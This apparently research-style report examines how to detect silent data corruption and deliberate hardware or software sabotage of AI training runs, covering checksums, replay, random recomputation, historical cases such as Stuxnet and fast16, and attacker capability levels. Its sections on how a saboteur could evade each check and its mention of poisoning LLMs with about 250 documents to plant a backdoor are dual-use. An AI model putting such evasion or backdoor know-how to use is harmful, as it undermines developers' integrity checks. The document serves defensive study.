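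ByteDance's count is more complete, because the company also looked for errors that didn't stop the run. Its detection system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, according to Lei and colleagues. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so the average gap between incidents on such a cluster is

$$\frac{35{,}000{,}000}{18\times 240{,}000}\approx 8.1\ \text{days}$$

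At that rate, Reflection's pretraining of Beam would have had one or two incidents. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss. The Llama 3 figure includes only interruptions, so it may leave out most of the corruption in that run.

The rate falls as operators remove bad hardware. ByteDance found 13 of its incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second. Meta (2025) puts the frequency at about one fault per thousand devices.

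Because silent data corruption also happens by accident, a deliberate fault that appeared once a week would look accidental, but one that appeared every hour would not.

### Tests before and between jobs

The simplest check is to give a GPU work with a known answer. ByteDance tests GPUs this way before they join a training cluster. Meta tests its machines during maintenance, which covers all of them every 45 to 60 days. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal jobs, which covers the machines within days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which every machine runs one training step of the same reference model on the same input. Healthy machines produce identical bits, so any machine that differs is faulty.

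Many defects appear only under particular conditions. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and the loss went wrong in only one run. The errors also depended on the size of the numbers the GPU was multiplying. No test can cover every combination of operation, number range and temperature.

The estimates of how well these tests work all come from ByteDance, and they appear to conflict. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds 70 percent of GPUs with silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests miss more than 60 percent, and that the three they tried found between 20 and 37.5 percent. In Lei and colleagues' study, the vendor's diagnostics found only two of eight faulty machines.

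Lei and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the 70 percent to earlier screening. All eight machines had passed strict tests before they entered the cluster. If a test finds 70 of 100 defective GPUs and the operator removes them, the same test will find very few of the remaining 30. Screening probably explains much of Zheng and colleagues' result too, since most of their GPUs became faulty after entering service, but they also tested a different set of tools.

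Neither percentage is a good guide to the chance of catching an attack, because a saboteur who obtains the same diagnostics can keep adjusting a fault until it passes them.

Crash reports may also provide evidence. Meta looks for unusual program errors that might point to a bad processor, and says this works 41 percent better than testing across its data centres. When Zheng and colleagues tried the method on GPUs, it found only 17.5 percent of the defective ones. A GPU that miscalculates during training often causes no error for the software to report, or causes one long after the damage.

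### Checksums on matrix multiplication

AEGIS checks calculations while the model is training. Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*. If **1** is a column of ones, multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row, and the rules of algebra require that

$$(AB)\mathbf{1}=A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product, and the right side reaches the same totals without calculating the product. For example,

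$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by those two numbers also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU had produced 23 instead of 22, the first total would be 42 and the totals would not match. For large matrices, this check takes thousands of times fewer operations than the multiplication itself.

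In low-precision training, the two totals rarely match exactly because of rounding. Lei and colleagues found that rounding hid most errors when they added up the final BF16 results. GPUs keep the intermediate sums in FP32, and using those instead made the check about 10,000 times as sensitive. If the totals differ by more than the current limit, AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy, recalculates it when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the two results bit by bit.

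AEGIS slowed ByteDance's production training by 0.86 percent. It kept the slowdown that small by calculating checksums for only a sample of operations. Fuller checking slowed training by at most 2.6 percent in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs.

Unlike comparisons between devices, a checksum can work even if every GPU has the same fault. But an attacker can choose errors that cancel out, which random errors almost never do. If the first row of the example became 18 and 23, it would still add up to 41. For some multiplications, AEGIS also adds up the columns, which makes such errors harder to construct but not impossible. Each GPU also calculates its own checksums, so malicious firmware or a malicious kernel could falsify them.

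### Doing the same calculation twice

To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. The two versions are identical if the GPU is healthy and the order of operations is fixed. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the two. This comparison exposed 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings exposed the other six. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to attention's queries and keys, calculating them twice because errors there are hard to detect afterwards.

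These checks repeat the work on the same GPU and compare fingerprints of the two results. They catch accidental faults because those faults are erratic. In every incident Lei and colleagues saw, the faulty GPU sometimes did the same work correctly. Xia and colleagues assume that a temporary fault won't corrupt both calculations in the same way. But a hidden circuit triggered by a particular input could produce the same wrong answer both times, so the fingerprints would match.

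While training the models in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), engineers used software that immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 steps overall. The system usually identified a faulty chip within minutes, which could take hours in earlier runs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes a similar check, which recalculates the latest step when an update to the weights looks harmful. Neither method detects corruption that leaves the metrics looking normal.

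Meta describes a check that runs whether or not metrics look suspicious. Separate "shadow" machines repeat training steps at random times, and if their results differ from the main run's, training stops while engineers investigate the machines involved. An attacker would find this check harder to avoid because its timing is unpredictable and a different machine repeats the work. Meta warns that the check requires major changes to the training software and a lot of extra data movement.

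### Replaying training on two replicas

Comparing two machines bit by bit requires *deterministic training*, in which healthy hardware always gives identical results. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary between runs and affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

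ByteDance fixes the order of additions, the choice of kernels and the sequence of random numbers throughout production training. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. Making different types of GPU produce identical results can add much more time, as the 60 percent slowdown with Verde showed.

Their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, uses this determinism to find a defective GPU:

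1. After an anomaly such as a loss spike, the system reloads a recent checkpoint.
2. It divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete replicas of the model, and gives both halves the same data.
3. It hashes the numbers that pass between pipeline stages and compares the hashes from the two halves.
4. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, a third replica on spare machines does the same work.
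5. The developer removes the suspect group of machines and resumes training, usually within an hour.
6. Engineers replay the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy one, and compare them layer by layer until they find the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it.

Zheng and colleagues developed SDCHunter after studying 23 defective GPUs, and it has since handled 40 incidents. Its screening stage takes fewer than 100 steps and slows training by about 3 percent while it runs. SDCHunter caught 91 percent of the faults the team injected deliberately. It also found every confirmed defective GPU in recorded production cases, but the number of defective GPUs that every method missed is unknown.

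An older ByteDance method replays the job twice, dividing the machines into different groups each time. The faulty machine is the one that belongs to both failing groups. This works best if only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. An attacker who had tampered with several machines could make several groups fail in each round, so engineers would have to examine more machines.

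### When the fault is deliberate

These checks would probably catch a tampered GPU that keeps corrupting the same kind of calculation. Its results would differ from a healthy GPU's during replay, and the developer would remove it. SDCHunter has found accidental defects that appeared in as few as one in 100 million replays, though finding such a rare fault takes a great many replays.

A fault that needs a trigger can stay inactive during offline tests. If the trigger is in the training data, replaying that data may reactivate the fault and expose it, but a trigger based on a clock or counter might not recur. One GPU at ByteDance passed every offline test straight after a reboot, then failed again a month later. That fault was accidental, but an attacker could design one to behave the same way.

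Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing replicas is inconclusive if they all have the same corruption. In that case, they would use known-good machines and the vendor's diagnostics. This is a reasonable plan for accidents, since defects are rare and mostly independent. It fails if the vendor tampered with every chip, because no good machine of that model exists and the diagnostics come from the attacker.

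| Check | Recurring fault on a few GPUs | Fault that waits for a trigger | Same fault on every GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a known answer | Often found, if the test recreates the right conditions | Missed unless the test includes the trigger | Found only if the fault is active and the answer came from other hardware |
| Checksum | Found if the error is large and doesn't cancel | Found if it acts during a checked operation | Found under the same conditions |
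| Repeat on the same GPU | Found if the fault is erratic | Missed if the trigger works both times | Missed if the fault is consistent |
| Replay on identical GPUs | Found if the fault recurs | Found if the replay recreates the trigger | Missed |
| Repeat on different hardware | Found if larger than rounding differences | Found if the check covers an affected operation | Found if larger than rounding differences |

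If the suspected fault is in firmware, the developer may be able to compare results with a few GPUs of the same model running firmware that independent reviewers have checked. Without a fault, the results should match bit for bit. Attestation can help confirm which firmware version each GPU started. If the fault might be in the circuit, the developer needs a chip of a different design, and the comparison has to allow for differences in rounding.

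As with a small bias in the gradients, averaging many comparisons can reveal a bias smaller than the rounding differences. If those differences are random, a bias one hundredth of their typical size would be three times as large as the noise left in the average after 90,000 comparisons. A single large matrix multiplication produces millions of numbers to compare. However, untampered hardware and software can also have biased rounding, as in the FlashAttention failures. An attacker could also keep the overall average close to zero by altering only a few chosen weights.

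### Recomputing a random sample

Random checks can catch tampering with single operations, as they can with whole training steps. If a developer recomputes a random 0.1 percent of all operations on independent hardware, and the attack needs 5,000 tampered operations, the chance that all of them avoid the checks is

$$(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 0.0067$$

or about 0.7 percent. On a run the size of Beam's, the recomputation would take about as much work as six of its 6,144 GPUs, plus the cost of moving the data. The result is encouraging, but it rests on several assumptions.

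| Assumption | How it could fail | Chance that the attack escapes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't predict the checks | The tampered GPU gets a sign that a check is coming and calculates correctly | Up to 100% |
| The checking hardware doesn't have the same fault | Both machines use the same tampered chip or firmware | 100% |
| The developer selects each operation separately | The developer selects whole steps, and all the tampering falls within five of them | 99.5% |
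| The checks cover every kind of operation | Half of the tampered operations are of a kind that nobody checks | 8% |
| A check always recognises a wrong result | Only one check in ten does, because most errors are within the rounding tolerance | 61% |
| The stored inputs are correct | The attacker changed a weight in memory, so both machines start from the wrong number | 100% |
| The attack needs 5,000 operations | It needs only 100 | 90% |

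To keep the checks unpredictable, each GPU could send a hash of its result before the developer selects an operation to check. The GPU then can't correct the result after learning of a check. The developer would have to keep the inputs, or be able to recreate them, until the selection.

After ByteDance deployed AEGIS, the tool missed one faulty GPU because it didn't check for errors outside the model's main layers. Other methods found the GPU.

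Stored weights need a separate check. Hashing them after each update and again just before the next, then comparing the two hashes, could catch a bit flipped in between. AEGIS caught an accidental flip of this kind within a single step. One bit of a number in HBM changed between the forward and backward passes, and the fingerprints no longer matched, although ECC hadn't reported an error.

### After an alarm

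An alarm caused by an attack would be one of many. At Google, 94 percent of the repeated steps had no hardware corruption. Engineers at ByteDance usually suspect the code first, and Zheng and colleagues describe them spending days or weeks on software before considering the hardware.

Operators also have good reason to put recovery ahead of finding the cause, since thousands of GPUs may be sitting idle. Wan and colleagues' system sometimes removes a group of eight machines when only one or two are likely to be faulty. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, immediately removing machines resolved about 33 percent of failures, and restarting alone resolved another 23 percent. An intermittent attack could easily end up among the failures resolved by restarting.

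ECC error counts would help distinguish Rowhammer from a fault in the GPU's logic. Zheng and colleagues found no connection between ECC counts and silent corruption in their defective GPUs, whose clock speeds and temperatures also looked normal. Rowhammer should raise the counts. When Lin and colleagues attacked an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors for one silent change. If a training GPU behaved similarly, wrong results without ECC errors would make Rowhammer a less likely cause, though ECC can miss a flip, as it did in the HBM fault at ByteDance.

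A high number of memory errors doesn't prove an attack. Faults in high-bandwidth memory interrupted Llama 3's training 72 times in 54 days. To tell an attack from a defect, investigators would need the time and memory address of each error, and a list of the programs running on the GPU. Errors that stay with one GPU whatever it runs suggest a defect. If errors instead follow one program from GPU to GPU and cluster in neighbouring memory rows, that program is the most likely cause.

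The most useful record of an arithmetic fault is the exact data and code that triggered the alarm. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping it so that engineers can replay rare faults. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, the wrong numbers appeared at regular intervals in a matrix, and the team traced them to one of the GPU's execution units. That pattern points to a physical defect. Errors that always affected the same model weights, whichever unit did the calculation, would be much more suspicious. So would a fault that occurred every time for one exact input and never for similar ones.

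The developer should also keep the compiled kernels. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in ByteDance's training software made a kernel write outside its allotted memory. A malicious kernel could cause the same alarm, and replacing the GPU wouldn't stop that kernel.

Records from outside the training job can help investigators connect incidents that look unrelated. These records include each GPU's delivery batch and repair history, its firmware measurements, changes to its voltage or clock settings, and logins to its server's BMC. If several GPUs from one shipment make the same error, the cause could be a bad production batch or someone tampering with the shipment. Investigators will have a better chance of finding out which if the operator sets a few of those GPUs aside before anyone resets them, reinstalls their firmware or returns them to the supplier.

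## Has computation been sabotaged covertly before, and who could do it here?

At least two malware operations, almost certainly run by governments, covertly corrupted industrial or scientific computing, and outsiders took years to work out what they did. Both used software rather than altered chips. The accused in the best-known case of alleged AI training sabotage was an intern with access to the code. States are the most likely to attempt the most difficult hardware attacks, but they usually have easier ways to get what they want.

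### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* attributes Stuxnet to the US and Israel and reports that a Dutch mole installed it in autumn 2007.

*Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes the earliest known version of Stuxnet, which may date to November 2005. It spread through infected project files for the Siemens controllers that ran the plant's valves. After waiting about a month for the plant to run steadily, it recorded normal sensor readings and then closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) reports that the recording lasted 21 seconds and looped during the attack, so both the control-room screens and the automatic alarms received normal readings. Langner thinks the attackers wanted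 the centrifuges to wear out early, because destroying hundreds at once would have led engineers to the cause fairly quickly.

A simpler version followed in 2009. It raised the rotor speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that this version didn't need to replay recorded readings, though many accounts claim that it replayed them. It suspended the normal control program, so any display would have kept showing the last speed, and rotor speed is normally constant anyway. Staff could probably have heard the change without their ear protectors.

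Someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public malware scanner in November 2007, but nobody recognised it. A small Belarusian antivirus company found the later version in June 2010. That version was much easier to notice because it copied itself from machine to machine, and by late September Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers. It still contained the code of the earlier attack, and Langner argues that without that code, analysts might never have identified the stealthier early version.

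It isn't clear how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a system for isolating failed ones and running without them, which gave the attackers excellent cover. The frequent failures in large training clusters offer a saboteur similar cover.

### fast16

The malware called fast16 is a closer precedent for tampering with training, because it changed the results of calculations. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it, *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*, which dates the malware's main components to the summer of 2005. Fast16 spread between Windows computers that had weak administrator passwords, and it did not install itself on any machine with one of 18 security products.

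On each computer, fast16 installed a driver that scanned programs as they loaded from disk. When it found particular sequences of instructions, it rewrote them in memory and left the file on disk unchanged. Most of its 101 rules redirected the program or located data, but one inserted a block of arithmetic that rescaled numbers in the program's arrays. SentinelOne couldn't identify the target with certainty, but suggested three engineering simulators as candidates.

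Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of these, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN, both of which can simulate explosions. The malware acted only in full simulations of high explosives, and two of its three methods took effect only once the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density uranium reaches only in an imploding bomb. One method then lowered the calculated pressure in proportion to the extra density, so that it would reach 1 percent of the true value at 60 grams. The error would be about 3 percent at 31 grams and about 10 percent at 33. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, told Zero Day that engineers probably wouldn't have found an error of 1 to 5 percent unusual.

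SentinelOne points out that repeating the calculation on a separate computer would have exposed the sabotage. But fast16 copied itself across the local network, so a second machine there would probably have given the same wrong answer. The attackers created this common-mode fault entirely in software, without controlling a factory.

The engineers using the simulators may well have noticed something was wrong. The malware had rules for up to ten builds of the simulators, and Symantec found signs that the attackers added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers went back to the older version because they distrusted their results, and the attackers then adapted the malware to it.

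Someone uploaded a sample of fast16 to a public malware scanner in October 2017, about twelve years after it was built. A SentinelOne researcher, who knew the name fast16 from a leaked NSA tool, found the sample in 2019 but could not decipher it until he and a colleague used AI. Even in 2026, almost no antivirus products flagged it.

Analysts agree on much of what the code does, but they have inferred most of its history. Albright is confident that the target was Iran, though he can't exclude North Korea or Syria. The leaked tool suggests that the US or an ally made fast16 and that someone used it, but nobody has published evidence from an infected laboratory. Zero Day reports that the false results made a bomb design look like a failure, while Symantec leaves open the possibility that they sometimes made it look like a success. The Chinese security company Antiy is sceptical of the disclosure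 itself and treats it as a show of strength in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet is doubtful, because the attackers were already preparing Stuxnet in 2005.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it alleged had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The company alleges that he altered code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It dismissed him in August, so the alleged tampering lasted weeks or months before the company acted.

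The scale of the disruption at ByteDance is disputed. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) describes messages claiming that the sabotage affected over 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such figures seriously exaggerated and said its official projects were unaffected, according to Insurance Journal (2024). It sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 8,000 GPUs for just under three days. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing court accepted the case, though this doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

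| | Stuxnet | fast16 | ByteDance intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Infected project files, probably carried in by a person | Spread across a local network; first entry unknown | Employee access |
| Change | Valve positions, then rotor speeds | Results of explosion simulations | Training code (alleged) |
| Time before discovery | About two and a half years from the first known sample | At least 12 years before outsiders had a sample | Weeks to months |
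| How it came to light | A later version spread widely | A leaked file name and a search of old malware | Company investigation |
| Established | What the code does and that it targeted Natanz | What much of the code does | The dismissal and the lawsuit |
| Alleged or unknown | How much damage it did | Victim, maker and effect | The tampering, its motive and its cost |
| Layer | Control programs on industrial controllers | Operating system driver | Training software |

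None of the three cases involved a malicious chip or replaced firmware. Stuxnet came closest, because it took over controllers below the level operators could see. These cases can't show how long sabotage usually stays hidden, since the table leaves out operations nobody has found. But even two and a half years is far longer than the 22 days Reflection spent pretraining Beam.

Precision also made the attacks fragile. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made Stuxnet's early attack useless. Rearranging the GPUs in a training run could defeat an implant in the same way.

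### Who could attempt each hardware attack

RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five levels of *operational capacity* (OC) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The levels describe the resources behind a single operation, so the same government could run one operation at OC3 and another at OC5. RAND studied the theft of weights, not the sabotage of training, so the last column is an estimate based on the published hardware attacks.

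| Level | Typical attacker | Rough effort | Hardware attacks plausibly within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Known flaws in a badly exposed BMC |
| OC2 | Skilled professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Known BMC flaws; repeating published Rowhammer attacks on workstation cards |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | New BMC flaws, cluster-management tools, firmware flaws in older GPUs |
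| OC4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Altering equipment before delivery; perhaps flaws in current GPU firmware or Rowhammer on HBM |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A hidden circuit in a GPU; stolen firmware signing keys |

These estimates cover breaking in or disrupting a run. Money alone wouldn't be enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining.

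Headcount can also understate the capability an attack needs. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, which would suggest OC3. But the attackers also needed the plant's designs, a copy of its equipment for testing and stolen certificates to sign their drivers. Langner argues that others could copy the general tactics without a state's resources. That seems right for crude sabotage, but much less so for an attack tailored to one plant or model.

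A chip vendor doesn't fit the scale well, because it already has the designs and signing keys that others would spend a fortune to get. A vendor's position has been abused before, though for spying rather than sabotage. In 2020, the Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 and for decades sold foreign governments cipher machines with weakened encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden also describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding implants, again for spying.

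### What security standards ask for

RAND matches each attacker level with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, intended to stop it. It lists supply-chain attacks and recruited insiders among the routes to a model's weights, and recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, restricting access and using confidential computing. In 2024, it judged that developers couldn't yet reach SL5 and would need help from national-security agencies.

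Some protections against theft do little against sabotage. Limiting how fast data can leave a cluster slows the theft of one of Beam's 7.7-terabyte checkpoints, but it doesn't stop an implant that is already inside the cluster and doesn't need to send data out.

In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published practices for developers of generative AI, which include checking the integrity of training data and protecting weights from unauthorised changes. In its general firmware guidelines of 2018, NIST recommends that devices protect their firmware, detect changes to it and restore a good version. A developer could follow all of this guidance without ever recomputing a training step on independent hardware, so the arithmetic could still go unchecked.

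Standards also differ in which attackers they cover. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ASL-3 standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, which are the attackers most likely to manage an implant in a GPU.

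### Would anyone choose this route?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known case that states will sabotage one another's AI training. They argue that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, and would try to stop it by anything from covertly degrading training runs to bombing data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

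Stuxnet and fast16 both seem to have been long, expensive efforts to slow a rival's strategic programme by making its machines or results unreliable. According to Zero Day, the aim was to buy time for negotiations. Hardware tampering would suit that aim, but it fits deterrence less well, because a rival that blames its failures on bad luck has no reason to give up.

The argument against hardware sabotage is mostly that it is costly and unreliable. Theft is a proven alternative, and it gives the attacker something to use. In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes thousands of stolen pages, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that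 they concerned AI chips. But stealing a rival's secrets doesn't slow the rival down, so theft can replace sabotage only if the attacker's goal is to catch up.

For planting a backdoor, poisoned text is a much stronger alternative to hardware tampering, because the attacker doesn't have to find the right weights to change. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion weights, although the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. An attacker can put such documents on the public web without access to the training cluster. But developers can filter their data, and nobody knows whether a subtler backdoor would survive in a frontier model.

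A recruited insider could serve almost any of these aims. If ByteDance's allegations are true, one intern disrupted a project using only access to its code. But insiders are risky to recruit because they can confess, change sides or leave a record in the code history. They can also make a technical attack possible, as the mole at Natanz apparently did.

Hardware looks most attractive to an attacker who already controls it, such as a vendor or a state that can compel one. But that attacker also has the most to lose, because an implant that quietly collects secrets may be useful for years, and using it to spoil a training run would give engineers a reason to look for it.
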